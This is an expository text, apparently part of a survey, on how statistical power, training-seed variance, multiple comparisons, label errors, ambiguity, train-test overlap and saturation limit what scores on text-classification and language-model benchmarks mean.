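Card and colleagues measured how often published comparisons had enough statistical power. For each GLUE task, they estimated the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that a paired test would detect with 80% power, then compared that gain with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result. Among these tasks, MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, QQP tests whether two questions do, and MNLI tests natural language inference.

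| Task | Average claimed gain (points) | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Best accuracy (%) | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.63 | 1.62 | 92.0 | 1,725 |
| SST-2 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 97.2 | 1,821 |
| RTE | 3.89 | 1.23 | 91.7 | 3,000 |
| MNLI | 0.97 | 0.67 | 91.6 | 9,796 |
| QQP | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91.0 | 390,965 |

On SST-2, a new model would have to remove more than a third of the remaining errors for a test to detect the gain reliably. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging SST-2 and MRPC or no longer using them to compare models. They estimate that 46% of 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers had adequate power, and that 51% would have passed a significance test, which most of the papers had not reported. Because the papers gave only final scores, these estimates rely on typical gains and typical agreement between models. By the same method, AG News has 80% power only for gains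 of at least about 0.6 points over XLNet, or 13% of its remaining errors.

Low power also makes significant gains look too large. Card and colleagues give the example of a model that is truly 2 points better than another, with 500 test items and agreement on 90% of them. On average, the better model is right on 30 of the 50 disagreements, for a *z* of 1.4, and the power is about 25%. A significant result requires a net lead of at least 14 items, or 2.8 points, so every significant result in the better model's favour overstates the gain. On average, a significant result exaggerates it by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. If researchers publish mainly significant comparisons, small test sets will lead to many inflated gains in the literature, and later replications will seem disappointing.

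### Training the same model again

McNemar's test compares two particular trained models, but papers usually draw conclusions about two designs, each of which could have produced many different models. A bigger test set gives a more exact score for the model the researchers happened to train, but no information about the others.

*Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) compares two networks that find names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 score of 91.21 for their network and concluded that it was significantly better than the one by Lample and colleagues, which scored 90.94. Reimers and Gurevych reran the published code with many random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

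| System | Reported F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The median scores reverse the published order, and none of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. One system uses a convolutional network to read the characters of a word, and the other uses an LSTM. When Reimers and Gurevych kept all other settings the same, the difference between these designs was not significant on this task.

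*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) measured how often random seeds mislead a significance test. For each of seven sequence-tagging tasks, Reimers and Gurevych trained 100,000 copies of one network, split them into two groups, and compared pairs across the groups as if they were different designs. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of pairs, but it found one in 10.7% to 34.5%, depending on the task. Training 50 copies on each side and comparing the ones with the best validation scores helped only a little, and still gave false alarms in 9% to 29% of cases. Validation and test scores were only weakly correlated, so the copy with the best validation score often had an ordinary test score.

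The test worked correctly. One copy often was better than the other and would have stayed better on new text, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the design.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE classification tasks. They varied only the order of the training data and the random initial weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the parameters. Over 225 runs on SST-2, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Two single runs of the same model would therefore often differ by 0.4 points, and a lead below about 0.8 points could come from these random choices alone. Averaging five runs for each model lowers that limit to about 0.35 points.

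On smaller datasets the variation was far larger. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, the standard deviation was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed and scored close to random guessing. The best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model. On MRPC, which has 3,700 training examples, the best run scored 91.4, ahead of the published scores for XLNet (89.2) and RoBERTa (90.9). On a task of that size, a lucky seed can therefore raise the score more than a new generation of models. The result doesn't show that BERT is the better model, since nobody had run the other two models 625 times.

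The SST-2 validation set in that study has 873 sentences. In the ablation by Yang and colleagues, XLNet beat BERT-base by 0.57 points, which is five sentences on a set of that size. They reported the median of five runs, which reduces the effect of random seeds, but a difference of five sentences is too small to be significant in a paired test.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured sources of chance variation on five tasks, including BERT on SST-2 and RTE. They varied one source at a time, with 200 training runs for each. Drawing a different sample of the data caused the most variation, and √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) predicted its size well. Changing the random start generally caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the data caused about as much variation as changing the random start, and so did repeating the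 search for good settings, even though each search tried 200 settings. The test set is therefore usually the largest source of chance variation, but a significance test that accounts only for the test set leaves out a good deal.

Bouthillier and colleagues also compared the total variation on each task with the history of published records, and found that the improvements were about the same size as the variation. They then simulated researchers who train each model once and accept the new one if its lead is as large as a typical published improvement. This rule accepted about 10% of models that were no better and rejected about 75% of those that were better. When they averaged 50 runs but kept the same threshold, the rule accepted under 5% of models that were no better and rejected about 90% of those that were better.

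Another recommended rule is to train both models many times with new data splits and seeds, and count how often the new one wins. The new model counts as better if its win rate is reliably above one half and could plausibly be as high as 75%. The second condition is needed because a large enough experiment can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. In simulations, this rule had a false-alarm rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of real improvements.

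Repeating only the random start, the usual practice, gives surprisingly little information. If *k* runs have variance σ² each and a correlation ρ with each other, because they share a data split and settings, the variance of their average is:

σ²/*k* + ρσ²(*k* − 1)/*k*

The first term shrinks with more runs, but the second approaches ρσ². In the best case that Bouthillier and colleagues found, 100 runs with new random starts were equivalent to about two fully independent repetitions. Changing the data split and every other random choice as well made the runs less correlated without extra computing time. A full repetition would also include a new search for settings. With a new search each time, 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours with a single search.

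### Many datasets and many models

Papers on text classification often report results on seven or eight datasets. If a new model is no better than the old one and the datasets are independent, the chance of at least one significant result in its favour across eight datasets is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%. This assumes that the test's false-alarm rate is the intended 5%. Reimers and Gurevych found a rate of 22% for English names after picking the best of 50 runs, which would raise the chance to about 60%. A gain on only one of eight datasets is therefore weak evidence, while gains of similar size on all eight are much stronger evidence.

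A simple correction is to divide the 5% level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is less strict, sorts the *p*-values (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal) from smallest to largest. With 36 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. After a correction of this kind, only two of the six apparent improvements in the 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues remained significant.

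In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method to the 36 pairs among nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and one of them was between the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone (*z* between 2.2 and 2.4). More of the gaps would probably be significant in a paired test, which compares models question by question, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores.

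Choosing the best of several versions by their test scores has a similar effect. If nine equally good networks made unrelated errors, the best would on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. For VDCNN's 91% accuracy on AG News, that is almost half a percentage point. The bias is smaller when the networks share errors. The VDCNN and character-network figures in the earlier comparison are both the best of several versions, so their biases roughly cancel. A single run of another model, however, would be at a disadvantage against either.

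### Error bars for large language models

A fine-tuned BERT gives a text the same label every time, but a large language model usually draws its answer at random from the likely ones, so its score can change without retraining. Wang separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if each answers every question once and the test is unpaired. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually greater than data noise once the questions are paired.

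*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already recommended paired tests and repeated answers. It also covers groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. These questions are not independent, so they contain less information than their number suggests. According to Chandrahas, the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one. IMDb may have a mild form of this problem, because its test set has up to 30 reviews of the same film.

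Other researchers have looked for benchmarks that are useful despite the noise. Developers often compare designs or training data on small models and then train only the winner at full size. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied when this works, using 30 benchmarks and models trained on 25 collections of text. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst model, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score across the last few versions saved during training, also divided by the average. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test, the scores of a one-billion-parameter model varied within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 saved versions.

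The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether the ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, had little noise, but the models' scores were so close together that it was still hard to rank them. Heineman and colleagues could raise the ratio by averaging over saved versions of a model or by dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Some subsets with fewer than half the items predicted better than the full set. A larger test set is therefore not always better if the additional items are mostly noise.

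Wang objects to measuring noise from one training run because the model answers the same questions each time, so the measurement leaves out data noise. The objection is fair for claims about a skill in general, but it matters less for Heineman and colleagues, who asked whether a ranking carries over to larger models on the same benchmark.

When another language model does the scoring, its errors add to the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of judging model and the wording of its prompt. Adding items made the problem worse, because the error bars narrowed while the judge's bias stayed the same, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often.

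## How do wrong and ambiguous labels limit what a score means?

More test texts and training runs reduce chance variation but do not correct wrong labels. Most benchmark labels come from star ratings, website categories or quick judgements by paid workers, so some are bound to be wrong.

Wrong labels, ambiguous texts and overlap between training and test data are easy to confuse, but they affect scores in different ways. If a test label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. A wrong training label may make the model worse, but it doesn't change how answers are scored. Some texts fit two labels about equally well, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong. If a test text also appears in the training data, a model can get it right by memorising it.

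### Random errors in test labels

Suppose a task has two classes, a model's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *r* of the test labels is wrong at random. The model gets credit when both its answer and the label are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*). It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with two classes two wrong answers match. That has probability (1 − *a*)*r*, so:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*a*

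If a fraction *r* of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − *r*, and the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*r*. With 3% of the labels wrong, true accuracies of 98% and 99% are measured as 95.1% and 96.1%. The gap in points barely changes, but the better model's measured error rate is only 19% lower, even though it really makes half as many errors.

| Wrong labels | Model with 98% true accuracy | Model with 99% true accuracy | Measured gap (points) | Test texts needed |
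|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1.00 | 1× |
| 3% | 95.1 | 96.1 | 0.94 | 1.13× |
| 10% | 88.4 | 89.2 | 0.80 | 1.56× |
| 25% | 74.0 | 74.5 | 0.50 | 4× |
| 40% | 59.6 | 59.8 | 0.20 | 25× |

The last column follows from McNemar's test. With two classes, a flipped label switches which model counts as correct on a text where the two disagree, but it does not change the number of such texts. The expected lead is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*r*, and so is *z*. Because *z* grows with the square root of the number of texts, a test set needs 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many texts to reach the same *z* as with correct labels.

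This supports a common defense of noisy benchmarks, that a large test set still ranks models correctly if its label errors are random. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better model has the higher expected score. Amazon Full's test set, with 650,000 reviews, is easily large enough to compensate for random errors in 3% or even 10% of its labels.

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) added 5% wrong labels to IMDb and fine-tuned 40 versions of a model. The version with the best score on the noisy validation set had a measured accuracy of 90.1%, close to the 89.8% that the formula predicts from its true accuracy of 94.2%. It was only the tenth best of the 40 by true accuracy, so noise of this size can mislead researchers choosing between very similar models.

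With more than two classes, a model's wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label. If a fraction *r* of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes, label noise multiplies the true accuracy gap between two models by 1 − *rK*/(*K* − 1). This factor is 0.96 for a four-class set like AG News with 3% noise.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula assumes that a label's chance of being wrong does not depend on the text. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such errors from those that depend on the class and those that depend on the text itself. Labelling rules produce errors that depend on the text. One rule for IMDb labels a review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", and a set of such rules mislabelled 26% of the reviews.

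A model can learn systematic labelling errors because the mislabelled texts have something in common. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, all for the same reason, and the training labels have the same fault. Model A is right on 98% of all texts. Model B is right on 96% of the correctly labelled texts and repeats the annotators' mistake on 80% of the mislabelled ones.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
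|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Model B | 92.2% | 95.2% |

Model B ranks higher even though it is worse on both kinds of text. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Chong and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real labels, which gave the part of speech, such as noun or verb, of each word in a set of tweets. The majority vote of crowd workers differed from experts' labels on 20% of the words. A model trained on the crowd's labels scored 89.3% against those labels and 82.0% against the experts'. Random errors at that rate would have made the measured score much lower than the true one.

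*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, in 16 classes such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were faulty: 5.2% of the pages fit no class, 3.8% belonged in a different class, and 1.5% fit more than one. The share of faulty labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the pages labeled as letters that got a new label, 84% were memos.

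The best published accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If 3.8% of the test pages belong in another class, a model that classified those pages correctly could score at most 96.2%. In that case, a model that scores 98.8% must have reproduced more than two thirds of the wrong labels. The reported gains from one generation of LayoutLM, a leading model, to the next were smaller than this 2.6-point gap, at 0.19 points in one case and 0.82 in another. As an example of a wrong label, the dataset usually labels placeholder pages with the words "image not available online" as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set.

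### Wrong labels in the training data

Random errors in training labels do little harm. If 10% of the negative reviews are labelled positive at random, most reviews of any given kind still have the right label, so a model that does not memorise individual examples learns the right answer. Systematic errors, where similar reviews tend to get the same wrong label, are harder for a model to overcome.

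*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) varied the share of wrong training labels while keeping the test labels the same. A ModernBERT model fine-tuned on 2,818 examples to route and sort messages scored 86.9% without added noise. Replacing 10% of the training labels with random wrong ones lowered the score by 0.2 points, which is within chance variation. Replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. When the wrong label was always the option that models already confused with the right one, 20% noise lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from 20% random noise. Each noisy condition had only one training run, and language models wrote all the texts and labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to human-labelled data.

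Random and systematic label errors therefore need different remedies. A larger training set can partly make up for random errors in its labels, but if the training and test sets share systematic errors, a model that learns them gets a higher score.

### Finding wrong labels automatically

Checking every label takes a lot of work, so researchers usually use a model to pick out labels that look wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the best-known method, confident learning, to ten datasets, including three text datasets, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

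The method starts with a model's predicted probabilities for texts that the model did not train on. Cross-validation provides these by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others. Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives that class on texts labelled with it. If the threshold for "negative" is 0.8 and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.85 for a review labelled "positive", the method counts the review as probably negative. If a text passes the thresholds of several classes, the method uses the one with the highest probability. A model may give lower probabilities to one class in general, so a single cut-off would treat the classes unequally.

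These counts form a table of given labels against probable labels, and the share off the diagonal, where the two labels differ, is the estimated error rate. If that rate is 5%, the method flags the 5% of texts where the given label's probability is furthest below that of the most probable other label.

Northcutt and colleagues then showed each flagged text to five workers on Mechanical Turk, who did not know which label was the original. They counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. Amazon had too many flagged reviews to check them all, so they checked a random sample of 1,000.

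| Dataset | Texts | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (test set) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.1% |
| IMDb (test set) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.9% |

The 725 IMDb reviews counted as wrongly labeled include 552 on which the workers reached no majority. Only 173, or 0.7% of the test set, had a majority for the opposite label.

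Many workers spent very little time on each review, so Chong and colleagues suspected that some had answered without reading. They repeated the check on the same reviews with stricter screening. Agreement among workers on IMDb rose from 0.13 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of faulty labels fell from 725 to 541 on IMDb and from 732 to 510 on the Amazon sample, which would lower the Amazon estimate from 3.9% to 2.7%.

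The flagged list also misses errors. Chong and colleagues used a simpler method, fine-tuning a pre-trained model and ranking the test texts by the probability it gives their labels, lowest first. With an average of three DeBERTa models, 69% of the top 1,310 IMDb reviews had faulty labels, compared with 41% for confident learning, which used fastText. That is about 900 reviews, or 3.6% of the test set. XLNet's 3.20% error rate on IMDb is 800 reviews, so some of its errors are probably disagreements with faulty labels.

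Northcutt and colleagues had experts check images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, that the method had not flagged. The experts found problems with 16% of these images, which raised the estimated share of faulty labels from 6% to about 20%. Automatic detection also has trouble telling a hard example from a mislabelled one. Chibane and colleagues show that it can flag correctly labelled examples from rare classes, because models are less confident about them. Larson and Leach found that confident learning worked poorly on RVL-CDIP because the model had learned the label errors and was confident in them.

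### Do corrected labels change the ranking?

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the test labels, and the overall ranking hardly changed. This supports the claim that large test sets can tolerate noise. But the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the annotators' systematic mistakes. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if relabeled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

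Size may not be the whole explanation. A ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the new labels, which favours similar models on the corrected set, a bias that Chong and colleagues warn about in general. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked second and 28th on the corrected labels, so the details of training or image processing matter too. The experiment also covered only images, and the study includes no comparable test for IMDb or 20 Newsgroups.

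### Relabelling by people and by language models

People have relabelled some text benchmarks completely. CoNLL-2003 consists of news sentences, on which Ma and Hovy's name-finding system appeared to lead by 0.27 points. According to *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022), a manual check of its whole test set found at least one wrong label in 186 sentences (5.4%). Another correction relied mostly on algorithms, and many of its changes were wrong.

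In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) checked a smaller collection of scanned documents. They found that 11.7% of the documents were mislabeled or fit none of the available labels, and 16.7% had several valid labels. These problems accounted for 35% of a top model's mistakes.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) grouped the AG News test articles to find groups that a BERT model almost always got wrong. The model was about 94% accurate overall, but it classified all 45 stories in one group as World when they were labelled Business. They included a report on sales at the British supermarket chain Tesco and another on the Nigerian Senate approving a $1.5 billion claim against Shell. The Tesco story is plainly about business, and the model may have reacted to the name of a country. The Shell story fits both classes, but the scoring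 rule accepts only one.

Large language models can now do much of the searching for wrong labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models judge whether texts in four datasets agreed with their sources, using several prompts for each model. Two experts, who saw neither the models' combined answer nor the original label, then rechecked the texts where the two differed. The study found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the sampled texts, depending on the dataset, and the models scored up to 15% higher on the corrected labels. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

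Rechecking only the disagreements favours the models, though. With two possible labels, it can raise a model's score but never lower it, because every overturned label becomes the one the model predicted. Labels that the models and the original annotators both got wrong stay in the data. A fairer estimate would also recheck a random sample of the texts on which the models and annotators agree.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) also found annotation errors in about 42% of the 375 items it rechecked from two datasets for translating English sentences into logical formulas. The accuracy of leading language models rose by 11 to 23 points once these errors were corrected. The paper proposes using a language model to choose which items people should check.

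Correcting labels without human review is riskier. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), a language model labelled AG News texts with a 19% error rate. One automatic correction method, SIDYP, raised that rate to 29.9%, while the paper's own method lowered it to 16.3%.

### Texts with more than one right label

Some errors would remain even with careful annotators. If 60% of the people who write a certain kind of lukewarm review mean it as positive, the best prediction is "positive", and it is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all texts. For two classes, where *p* is the probability that a text is positive:

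Bayes error = average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If 90 of 100 reviews have *p* = 0.99 and the other ten have *p* = 0.6, the Bayes error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, and most of it comes from the ten unclear reviews. Ambiguity also shrinks the gap between models, as random noise does. On a text with *p* = 0.6, a model that picks the more likely label is right only 20 percentage points more often than one that picks the other label, which is the factor 1 − 2*r* with *r* = 0.4.

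Some benchmarks have a lower Bayes error by design. IMDb leaves out reviews with middling ratings and SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences, so both are easier than sentiment classification in general.

Researchers can't observe *p* directly, so they have to estimate it. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of a single class, and average the smaller of the two probabilities. This requires neither a classifier nor the texts. Soft labels can come from asking several annotators and taking the share who chose each class. According to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), such methods assume access to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

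With few annotators, the estimate is too low. Suppose each of three annotators independently calls a text positive with probability 0.6. All three agree 28% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero for that text. Otherwise one of them disagrees, and the estimate is one third. The average estimate is therefore 0.24, while the true value is 0.4. With 50 annotators the average is about 0.395, and with only one the estimate is always zero.

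Estimates also go wrong when the annotators work under different conditions from those that produced the original labels. Ishida and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which about 50 people had labelled each test image. They estimated the Bayes error on two-class versions of the task, and a Vision Transformer made fewer errors than this supposed minimum. This probably happened because the 50 people saw only shrunken images, while the original labels came from image searches on the full-size pictures and were then checked. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from the same 50 people, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly higher.

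Using a classifier's own probabilities as soft labels has the opposite problem. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the task looks clearer than it is and the estimated Bayes error is too low.

Another approach uses the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training text. Suppose the training set were so large that every test text had a neighbour with the same *p*. The classifier would be wrong whenever the two labels differed, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9 that is 18%, compared with 10% for the best classifier. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data and two classes, the nearest-neighbour error *R* and the Bayes error β satisfy:

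β ≤ *R* ≤ 2β(1 − β)

A nearest-neighbour error of 10% would therefore imply a Bayes error between 5.3% and 10%. Real training sets are too small for this to hold exactly, especially for text, where the most similar training example may be about something else. In Opitz's tests, gzip with a single neighbour had an average error of 24.6% over seven datasets. The many-class version of the bound would imply an average Bayes error of at least 13%, but BERT's average error was 11.9%.

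Ambiguity is clearest in datasets that rate reviews from one to five stars. XLNet's error rate was 27.05% on Yelp Full and 1.37% on Yelp polarity, which suggests that most of its errors on Yelp Full are between nearby ratings. When Northcutt and colleagues looked for label errors in Amazon reviews, they dropped all two-star and four-star reviews because these were too hard to tell from one-star and five-star reviews.

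If several readers guessed the star rating of each review, their guesses would measure how readers interpret reviews. The benchmark's label is the rating the writer chose, so the guesses would not settle how low the error on Yelp Full could go. CIFAR-10 has a similar mismatch.

The Bayes error also depends on the information the classifier has. A reviewer's other ratings might show how generous that person usually is, so a model with access to them could do better than any model limited to the review. Annotators who see only the text face the same limit. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three annotators relabelled the stance and sentiment of social media posts after looking up other posts by the same person.

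### Test texts that also appear in the training data

Wrong and ambiguous labels usually lower scores, while overlap between training and test data raises them. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on new texts, but 10% of the test texts also appear in the training set. If one model is right on 99% of these copies and the other on 94%, they score 90.9% and 90.4%. The half-point gap comes entirely from memory, since both models are equally accurate on new texts.

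Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. For each test page, they used numerical summaries to find the ten most similar training pages, then compared the images and text of each pair in detail. In a sample of 1,472 pairs that they judged by hand, the method made no false matches and missed about one true match in six, so the real share is probably higher. The share was almost the same for the validation set (35.4%), so dividing the pages again at random would not solve the problem.

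Larson and Leach's count of leaks includes copies of the same form filled in with different details, because a page's layout largely determines its class. But an office that receives the same form every week would want a classifier to recognise it, so whether these copies make the test unfair depends on how people will use the model.

Text benchmarks have also had test examples in their training data, as with the Filipino dataset on which the gzip classifier scored 99.8%. Sun and colleagues found a less obvious case in Yelp, where some test reviews from Yelp Full also appear in the training set of Yelp polarity. A model trained on both datasets may have already seen a test review with its positive or negative label, which rules out some of the five possible ratings. Sun and colleagues therefore left Yelp Full out of an experiment that trained a single BERT model on several datasets at once.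 The overlap does not help a model trained on only one of the two datasets.

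## When is a benchmark saturated, and what can it still show?

A benchmark has little left to measure once the best models make few errors beyond those caused by wrong labels and ambiguous texts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated only if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. This is stricter than the common usage, which requires only that the top scores stop rising.

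If the best models are tied well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The tie may come from a weakness all current models share, from noise, or from faults in the benchmark, and a new kind of model may break the tie. The definition doesn't require matching human accuracy, because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and models that have passed them may still differ reliably from one another.

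### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and estimate the standard error of the difference from an effective test size, *m*:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/*m*)

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−R²). If the two scores are equal, the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and a value of 0.9 or more very high.

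The effective test size is the square root of *n*, the number of test items. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full *n* would make the standard errors of the largest ones so small that they would hardly ever look saturated. On Math-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the first and fifth models score 99.2% and 98.2%. The effective size is 22.4, the standard error is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

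Suppose that XLNet (95.55%) and ULMFiT (94.99%) were the first and fifth models on AG News. The 7,600 test articles count as 87, so the standard error is 3.2 points, R is 0.17 and the index is 0.97, which is very high saturation. With all 7,600 articles, the standard error is 0.34 points, R is 1.63 and the index is 0.07, which is low saturation. The table repeats this calculation for both models on other datasets.

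| Dataset | Gap (points) | Index with √*n* | Index with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| DBpedia | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Yelp polarity | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| IMDb | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Yelp Full | 2.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Akhtar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their own data. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

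The exponent of 0.5 is a compromise and does not follow from a statistical argument. On AG News, it amounts to assuming that XLNet's score has a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 0.24. Training and tuning do add uncertainty that the usual formula leaves out, but the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues suggest that the increase is far less than ninefold. With this exponent, AG News would still count as highly saturated even if the fifth model made almost 50% more errors than XLNet (an error rate of 6.5% against 4.45%).

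Using the full *n* causes a different problem, because R is then the unpaired *z*. That *z* was too small to be significant for XLNet and ULMFiT, yet the index of 0.07 suggests the benchmark separates them well.

The index also does not measure whether scores are near the real ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 and is stagnated by the definition, even though its top models score only about 79%.

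Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the index with the best scores on four types of task. Highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had top scores near 100%. Most writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to the reader's taste, which partly determines the right answer in writing but is not in the prompt. The star ratings in Yelp Full may limit scores in a similar way.

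### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks used to test language models. These include GLUE but none of the eight large classification datasets. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14.

The age of a benchmark and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included several other properties. Before adjusting for the other properties, about 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. For any given pair of scores, R² is proportional to √*n*, so quadrupling the test set doubles R² and lowers the index.

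Keeping the test set private did not seem to reduce saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. Benchmarks with multiple-choice answers were no more saturated than those with free-form answers. Expert-written benchmarks had lower saturation indices than others of a similar age, and some, such as the puzzle collection ARC-AGI, were still unsaturated after years of use.

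### How GLUE filled up

GLUE, released in 2018, averages scores on nine language-understanding tasks, including SST-2. Its creators kept the test labels private. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports averages of 66.5 for a system based on ELMo, 72.8 for GPT, 80.2 for BERT and, by early July 2019, 88.4 for XLNet.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1, using crowd workers who received brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. In late May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman wrote the paper, the best model scored 83.9. XLNet passed the human estimate within about six weeks. GLUE's creators replaced it because they saw little room for improvement, not because the models were tied. XLNet was 4.5 points ahead of the best model from May, so GLUE might not have met the stricter definition of saturation at the time.

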